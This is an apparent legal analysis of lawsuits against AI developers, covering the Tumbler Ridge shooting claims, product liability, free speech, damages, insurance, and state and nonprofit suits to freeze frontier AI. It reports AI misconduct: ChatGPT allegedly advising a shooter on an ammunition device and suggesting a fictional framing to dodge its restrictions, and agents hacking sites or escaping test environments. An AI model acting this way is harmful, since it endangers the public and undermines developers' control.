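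In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and a member of staff at the local school, and finally herself. The parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven suits in San Francisco followed in April. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also filed complaints in San Francisco. On 21 September British Columbia announced that it had filed its own negligence suit in the same court. The province plans to spend any proceeds on the town, including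 a new school, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

The claimants say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the threat fell short of its threshold for calling the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent, *Tarasoff* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

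That reply is probably too narrow, because California courts have found a duty to protect in other relationships, such as a university's with its students. But in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) the state's Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not create a danger usually has no duty to protect others from it without a special relationship. The claimants therefore have good reason to argue that ChatGPT made the danger worse. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

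In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had read the conversations. The Portuguese patients would find it easier than any of these claimants to establish a duty, because the developer's own agent broke into the records firm.

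### Breach and defect

A claimant in negligence must next show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts look at what comparable companies do, what experts recommend and whether the defendant broke a safety statute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a developer whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. They thought existing law could plausibly make that developer liable. The Portuguese claimants would have a stronger case on this point because of the earlier escape.

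Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's behaviour. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. That rule helps claimants who can't see inside a model, but it applies only to products. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

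In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway departed from that pattern in *Garcia*. She allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction will be hard to apply to the Tumbler Ridge complaints, because a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is a design choice but injures people only through what the chatbot tells them. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

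Product liability would not help the Portuguese patients. The model that harmed them was still in testing, and a manufacturer is generally liable only for products it has put on the market.

### Free speech and Section 230

OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. One precedent supporting that view is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that he also rejects the comparison with defective products and doubts that lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech.

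Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. Her decision left the company free to raise the defence again and does not bind other judges. Even if the output is speech, First Amendment protection has limits. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) allowed a murder victim's family to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and claimants will struggle to prove anything similar about an AI developer. The widow in the Florida State University case argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The free-speech defence is especially poorly suited to the claim about failing to call the police, because that claim concerns a decision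 by OpenAI's managers, not anything the chatbot wrote.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the developer looks more like their author, although it can argue that the answers derive from users' prompts and other people's writing. OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*, but Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. The nearest appellate ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), concerned a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive recklessly. The court refused immunity because the parents who sued objected to Snap's own design, and chatbot claimants can use the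 same reasoning.

### Causation and the user's own act

The claimant must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach. British Columbia says in its complaint that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy", but it will have to prove that a call probably would have prevented it, even though the shooting came eight months after OpenAI closed the first account. Whether a call would have worked depends partly on what the police, doctors and school officials would have done. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that much of this evidence is in British Columbia and that a Californian court cannot compel it.

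A developer can also blame the person who directly caused the harm. Colin Doyle of LMU Loyola Law School told CBC News, in remarks republished by LMU Newsroom, that the legal system generally "disfavors" making a company responsible for other people's independent acts. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the company only if it could not have foreseen the misuse. They add that judges interpret foreseeability loosely and have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, so states may well reach different results.

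In *Raine*, OpenAI replied that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say he easily got around the safeguards by pretending to be writing fiction. According to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar she could avoid its restrictions by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI could hardly argue that this form of misuse was unforeseeable if its own product suggested it.

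The terms of use may also send disputes to arbitration, a private procedure with no jury and little publicity. A mother told the US Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped damages at $100. Arbitration clauses are much weaker against people who never used the product, such as a wounded student or a Portuguese patient. They can also fail against users. A federal judge in California refused to send claims against Microsoft to arbitration in an antitrust suit by ChatGPT users, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

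### Which losses count

American courts readily award damages for death, bodily injury and damaged property but are reluctant to do so for purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover their lost income. If a court applied that rule to the Portuguese example, the patients could claim for their injuries, but the hospitals would probably recover little for postponed treatment. The records firm would have to argue that the deleted files were damaged property, and courts disagree on whether data counts as property. A jury could also reduce the firm's award for leaving its password exposed, because California divides compensation according to fault.

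### What discovery reveals and settlement hides

A claimant whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the defendant's internal messages and question its employees under oath. In the thirty September complaints, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety reviewers. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Only OpenAI's records and its employees' testimony are likely to settle that dispute.

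British Columbia asked OpenAI for Van Rootselaar's conversations before it sued, and OpenAI refused. In the lawsuits, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered on 3 December 2026 that the conversations be made public on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the exchanges about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had objected, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a federal statute on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT.

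Discovery does not always have this effect. The parties normally exchange documents under a confidentiality order, and the public gains a right of access mainly to documents filed with the court. Claimants also have to hand over private material. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for a list of people who had attended their son's memorial.

Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and a settlement can keep the evidence confidential and leave the legal questions unanswered. British Columbia's premier said OpenAI had walked away from mediation with the Tumbler Ridge claimants before the thirty new suits were filed, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). If mediation had succeeded, the public might never have seen the conversations. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies and Google told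 the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, without disclosing terms. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers helped represent the family, still listed the case as active in February, and in late April NPR described it as being in settlement talks. A settlement would prevent an appeals court from reviewing Conway's rulings on speech and products.

Garcia and her family may reasonably prefer money and privacy to years of appeals. Legislatures can still limit what a settlement conceals. Florida law voids any agreement that hides a "public hazard", including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. It is uncertain whether that definition covers a chatbot.

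### Why copyright claims paid sooner

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Three writers had sued the company in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of books downloaded from pirate websites was not.

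Copyright law spared the authors most of the difficulties that injured people face. A copyright owner whose work is registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, the minimum was $360 million and the theoretical maximum $72 billion. Anthropic had copied the files itself, so it could not blame a user, and Section 230 expressly excludes intellectual property claims. Alsup had also allowed the authors to sue as a class, so Anthropic faced a single trial over all the books, which it could not risk losing.

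Injured people can rarely combine their claims like this, because the circumstances of each death differ, and they have no fixed amount of damages to rely on. Even so, the authors were only slightly faster, obtaining a settlement in 13 months, while Garcia reached an agreement in principle in about 15. The authors' settlement had a much larger known effect, partly because class settlements need a judge's approval and their terms are public. But it covered only past copying, and the fair-use ruling allowed Anthropic to continue training on books it had bought.

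### Why damages deter catastrophes weakly

Damages can deter carelessness because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. This deterrent works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer's work creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected loss to society is $2 billion a year. If the developer has $500 billion in assets, it can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is $50 million a year.

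| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $20 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from halving the risk | $1 billion | $25 million |

The developer bears 2.5% of the expected cost. A safety measure that halved the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the money for society, but damages alone would justify the developer spending only $25 million on it. If the possible disaster were twice as expensive, the developer's liability would not rise.

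The real incentive could be even weaker, because a court might not find the developer liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous", and a serious enough disaster could leave no working courts. But executives have reasons besides damages to avoid a catastrophe, such as protecting their reputations and their own lives. The calculation shows only that tort law adds little to those reasons when the possible loss is very large.

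### Strict liability

Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. They rarely extend it to new activities. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a statute that would extend it to frontier AI. The statute would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and the developer could not force them into arbitration or argue that the model had acted on its own. A company that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or versions derived from it.

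The main advantage is that victims would no longer need to reconstruct a laboratory's internal decisions. A developer would also have less reason to avoid looking for risks, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. But victims would still have to prove causation, and strict liability does not increase the developer's assets, so the 2.5% figure would stay the same. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that strict liability could discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for the harm it causes but could not charge for all the benefits. The five-year rule might end the release of the most capable open-weight models, since a developer can't monitor copies that other people run. The proposal would probably not help the Portuguese patients unless a court decided that the attack had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

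### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they still have the money. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer created. If the failing in the example above also had a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, the court would have to add about $20 billion to each award for the extra damages to average $2 billion a year.

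Present law would not allow punitive damages on that scale. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company generally pays only if one of its senior managers was involved. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit. In the Portuguese example, $20 billion would be several hundred times the €40 million loss. A statute could change California's rule but not the Supreme Court's limits, which are constitutional.

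For this calculation, a court must also estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the proposed awards will too. A court also can't add punitive damages after an escape that injures nobody, however alarming, because no one has a claim to add them to.

### Compulsory insurance

If a developer had to insure against damage beyond its own assets, it would pay for some of the risk in advance. In the example, fairly priced cover for the full $20 trillion would cost $2 billion a year, so a developer that halved the risk could save $1 billion a year in premiums. An insurer could also require precautions before providing cover, although van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers monitor their customers less effectively than this assumes.

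No insurer could honour such a policy. The American scheme for nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a fund that all reactor owners pay into after a serious accident. It provides roughly $16 billion, less than a thousandth of the loss in the example. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. If a legislature demanded more cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect forbid companies to develop frontier models.

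## Lawsuits that ask a court to halt or limit AI development

An injunction can stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, so it appeals to people who fear a catastrophe that no company could pay for. In 2026, Florida, eight other states and a coalition of nonprofits went to court to change what frontier developers do. Florida and the nonprofits want judges to restrict the development of new models, but no judge had done so by mid-November.

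### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It also alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Much of the evidence is OpenAI's own marketing, such as its assurances to parents and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state contrasts this marketing with a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. It wants to hold Altman personally liable because, it says, he decided which features went into the product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and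 Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, repayment of profits and an injunction.

The parties spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, citing the complaint's reference to the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had anticipated this and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claim. In September the federal court sent the case back, holding that a state consumer-protection claim does not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because it relies on a breach of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Other states that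 sue AI developers in their own courts will probably cite the decision.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, until trial, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*. The motion also asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, forbid misleading claims about its safety, and restrict human-like habits such as speaking in the first person. Much of the new evidence concerns AI agents. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, listed the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Florida also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents,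 though most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

Altman had spoken publicly about slowing down, and the state tried to use this against him. The state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But an executive who favours an industry-wide slowdown has not admitted that his own company is breaking the law, and OpenAI replied that it wanted policies covering every developer.

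Florida's request also goes well beyond the deception it alleges. A company that misleads its customers can usually comply with the law by telling the truth. The trade practices act is therefore a poor basis for an order about research on models not yet on sale, though it is a good one for an order about advertising. To reach that research, the state probably needs its nuisance claim, for which *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001) is an unfavorable precedent. In that case, a Florida appeals court refused Miami-Dade County's request for an injunction requiring gun manufacturers to redesign their weapons, because the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts, which was the legislature's job. OpenAI can also object that a Florida judge should not supervise work done in California.

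But Florida has some advantages over a private claimant. The state's courts usually presume irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to enforce its laws. They may also excuse the government from posting a bond, which is security for the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Reuters, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

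### Whether the suit caused OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and accounts of the reason differ. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters quoted a spokesperson in November as saying that the company had paused after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A reader could conclude from this that Florida's motion had worked before a judge ruled on it.

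The dates rule that out. On the day Florida filed the motion, Walker and Lotz wrote that OpenAI had "recently announced" the pause. OpenAI later gave exact dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It began eight days before the motion and ended three days after it. Florida had filed its original complaint almost 16 weeks before the pause, so the spokesperson's statement is accurate only if "filing" means that complaint. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI's managers more cautious, but the internet access incident is a much better explanation for the timing.

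OpenAI survived an eleven-day pause in training its best models, which could still matter in court because the company would find it harder to argue that any interruption would be ruinous. A freeze without an end date would cost far more, however. OpenAI can also argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it pauses voluntarily when something goes wrong and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. American judges tend to be sceptical of this argument when the defendant remains free to resume its earlier practices.

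### The eight state suits and the Meta settlement

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. All rely on state consumer-protection laws, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that teenage users spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

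These allegations concern how a finished product interacts with its users. If the states prove them, a judge could order changes such as age checks, warnings or limits on medical advice without deciding whether advanced AI is too dangerous to build. Such an order would be much easier to obtain than a freeze on new models, but it would do little about an agent that escapes from a test.

Meta's recent settlement indicates how much states can gain by acting together. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion, about 9% of its 2025 revenue, and to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. States have this leverage because they can seek a penalty for each violation, share lawyers and evidence, and sue without finding a victim who is willing to go to court.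 A company's terms of use also cannot force them into arbitration.

The agreement with Meta took nearly three years to reach, since most of the states had sued in October 2023, and it let Meta keep its business. A company facing enormous penalties will often accept safety features, but it has much less reason to stop developing its main product, so OpenAI is more likely to settle over children's safety than over the training of new models. The Meta agreement may still help people who want stricter rules for AI. Levy wrote that the new measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. An AI developer that alone had to accept limits would have the same reason to want them for everyone.

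### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, or from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, had earlier sued OpenAI there, but that case led to no restraint on the company.

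The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A private claimant can use it to obtain an injunction or get money back, but not to collect damages, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The word "unlawful" is particularly useful because it lets a claimant borrow a breach of almost any other law, even one that private people could not normally enforce. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

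- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No statute forbids the first two outright, so the nonprofits have to persuade the judge that general law does. Hacking is clearly illegal when a person does it on purpose. But most of the known break-ins happened during tests, and the developers may deny that a test counts as deployment.

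Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents as evidence, including the Hugging Face break-in, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an AI model that got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The nonprofits also quote AI company leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned of "civilization destruction". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

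### Standing through diverted resources

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten to cause, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. None of them claims that an AI agent broke into its computers.

Californian law accepts this kind of injury within limits. Since 2004, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet this requirement with the 200 to 250 hours of staff time it had spent helping its members respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. But the organisation must have spent the resources to counter the allegedly unlawful practice, and time or money spent preparing a lawsuit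 does not count.

Public Citizen and Heat Initiative can probably meet this test if their records show, for example, that staff dropped another project to help people affected by the agent incidents. The Alliance for Secure AI will find it harder because it was founded to warn the public about AI. All four must also connect their spending to particular practices by particular companies, so a general campaign about superintelligence would be weak evidence of an injury caused by Meta.

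The groups had a good reason to avoid federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an abortion drug by groups that opposed it, and held that an organisation can't create standing merely by spending money on advocacy. The same rule may make it hard for the developers to move the case out of state court, because a federal court without jurisdiction would normally have to send it back.

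### Public nuisance

The nonprofits' case borrows mainly from public nuisance law. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, including anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people, and the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. Swenson wrote that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, accusations that closely follow the code's wording.

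Public officials bring most public nuisance cases. A private claimant normally has to show a special injury, different from the one everybody else suffers. The nonprofits may avoid that requirement by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but the developers will argue that the legislature did not mean to let private groups avoid it so easily.

Courts have disagreed sharply about whether nuisance law applies to dangerous products. Lead paint and opioid painkillers produced the best-known modern rulings.

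| Case | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. ConAgra* (California, 2017) | Three companies had to pay to remove lead paint hazards from homes built before 1951 | They had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous |
| *State v. Lead Industries Association* (Rhode Island, 2008) | The state lost the verdict it had won from a jury | The companies no longer controlled the paint when it injured children, and the state had not identified a public right |
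| *San Francisco v. Purdue Pharma* (federal court in California, 2022) | The pharmacy chain Walgreens was liable | Its pharmacies had filled suspicious opioid prescriptions without proper checks |
| *State v. Johnson & Johnson* (Oklahoma, 2021) | The company escaped a $465 million judgment | The court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing and sale of lawful products |

The nonprofits chose a favourable state. The Californian precedent *ConAgra* makes the defendant's knowledge central, so the executives' warnings can be used as evidence. A company can hardly claim it was unaware of a danger that its chief executive describes in interviews. But the paint companies in that case knew about a poison that was already in the walls of people's homes, while the AI executives were mostly predicting what future systems might do, and the harm so far is much smaller.

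The manufacturers' lack of control over their products defeated the claims in Rhode Island and Oklahoma, but control is less of an obstacle to a claim about escaped agents. A paint manufacturer has no power over a tin it sold decades ago, whereas a developer runs its agents on its own servers and can switch them off. The developer has less control when a customer misuses a chatbot, and hardly any after it has published a model's weights. Courts can also reach opposite results under the same state's law. In 2021, a year before the Walgreens ruling, a California judge rejected a nuisance suit by several local governments against four opioid manufacturers because the governments had not proved that misleading marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions.

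Even *ConAgra* is a poor model for stopping an activity quickly. Local governments filed the first claim in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The United States had already banned lead paint in homes in 1978, so the companies paid to clean up old paint, and no judge had to decide whether to close a growing industry.

### Proving a danger that has not yet materialised

If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, the judge will weigh their chance of winning at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. To get an injunction after a trial, they would have to prove the violation and show that it was likely to continue or happen again. Several companies had more than one agent incident, which helps show that a violation is likely to happen again. It is much harder to prove that further development will probably cause a catastrophe.

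The nearest precedent for a lawsuit about the end of the world is *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project, too little for the environmental statute they relied on to apply. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that a speculative fear does not give a person standing to sue. It also found that the American government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an environmental report could not have caused the feared harm.

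The AI case avoids some of these defects. The nonprofits have sued the companies developing the technology, in the state where most of them are based, and state law on standing is looser. Expert opinion also differs between the two cases. Physicists at CERN, which runs the collider, had published reasons for considering it safe, whereas several heads of AI companies say their technology could be disastrous, and those statements are probably admissible against their own companies. But Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate about the future of AI in general. A judge could not infer from it how likely Claude is to cause a disaster, or how much a freeze on five developers would reduce the danger.

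A German court had to decide how likely a future harm must be before a company can be held liable for it. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE because melting glaciers threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of protection equal to its share of historic emissions, a little under 0.5%. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such a danger, even to a property on another continent. Lliuya still lost, because expert evidence put the chance of floodwater reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. Amodei's figure is far higher, but the German experts had studied a particular lake and house, and nobody has comparable data about superintelligence.

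A claimant can sometimes avoid this problem by suing over a missing safety assessment. In the early 1980s, University of California scientists planned to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage, in the first approved outdoor release of genetically engineered organisms. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin and his Foundation on Economic Trends sued the federal officials who had approved the test. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court kept the experiment on hold because the National Institutes of Health had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread, and Rifkin did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. But the court refused to stop the agency from approving other releases, and field tests went ahead in 1987.

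Rifkin won because a federal statute required the agency to study environmental effects before it approved the experiment. No federal agency has to approve the training of an AI model, so a claimant has no similar decision to challenge. The nearest equivalent is an assessment promised under SB 53, but only the attorney general can seek penalties if a developer skips it. Courts may also be less likely to halt a project over a missing assessment than they were in 1985. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms*, a 2010 case about genetically modified alfalfa, the US Supreme Court held that a breach of the environmental statute does not by itself justify an injunction.

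The nonprofits might be unable to afford an injunction before trial, even if the judge found the danger credible. California generally requires a private claimant who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond. If the injunction stopped five developers from improving their products, the companies would probably demand a bond of many billions of dollars. An injunction granted after a full trial needs no bond, but a trial could be years away.

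### Whether judges should make the decision

The developers will surely argue that Congress or the state legislature should decide whether to halt the development of advanced AI. A halt would affect investment, national security, medicine and millions of customers, few of whom would be represented in a San Francisco courtroom. California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when the claim would require them to decide complex economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused for this reason to rule on how health insurers pay medical providers.

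The nonprofits can answer that the legislature wrote the nuisance law and left judges to apply it to new dangers. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a company is safe from an unfair-competition claim only if another law bars the claim or clearly permits what the company did. SB 53 requires disclosure and does not permit anyone to build a system that escapes control, so it probably doesn't protect the developers from such a claim. But the legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 in 2025, and it chose transparency over a ban. A judge who ordered a freeze a year later would be going much further than elected officials had.

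The Dutch case against Shell shows that a court can accept a claimant's general argument and still refuse the order. In 2021 a district court in The Hague sided with the environmental group Milieudefensie and ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. This went further than the rules set by Shell's government. In 2024 the appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but set the order aside. It found that climate scientists had a range of reductions for the world as a whole but no agreed figure for one oil company. It also thought that cutting Shell's sales might not reduce emissions, because other companies could sell the same fuel. Shell already planned to cut the emissions from its own operations by more than the claimants wanted. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February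 2025.

A judge in San Francisco would have even less agreed science to work with. An injunction must be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids, but "more capable" could refer to a test score, the computing power used in training or the ability to carry out a particular kind of attack. These measures could conflict if, for example, a model were better at chemistry but worse at hacking. The replacement argument from the Shell case applies in part, since other companies, including Chinese ones, could continue to build more powerful systems while the five defendants waited. But a developer that stops testing hacking agents prevents its own agents from breaking into hospitals, whatever its competitors do.

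A narrower order would avoid many of these objections. A court could forbid a company from running hacking tests with its safeguards off until an independent expert confirmed that the test environment was isolated from the internet. In the Portuguese example, the records firm would be a better claimant for such an order than any of the nonprofits. It lost money directly, the tests took place in California, and the developer had already let one agent escape. The firm would still have to show that the testing was unlawful or unfair, which might be difficult if no employee meant to attack anyone. The developer would reply that it had since fixed the problem, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe it, given that its previous fix had failed.

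### The antitrust suit against a slowdown

Another group of claimants wants the courts to stop developers from slowing down. On 18 September a lawsuit in the federal court for northern California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (CBS News), the claimants say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. They argue that a slowdown would give paying subscribers less for their money.

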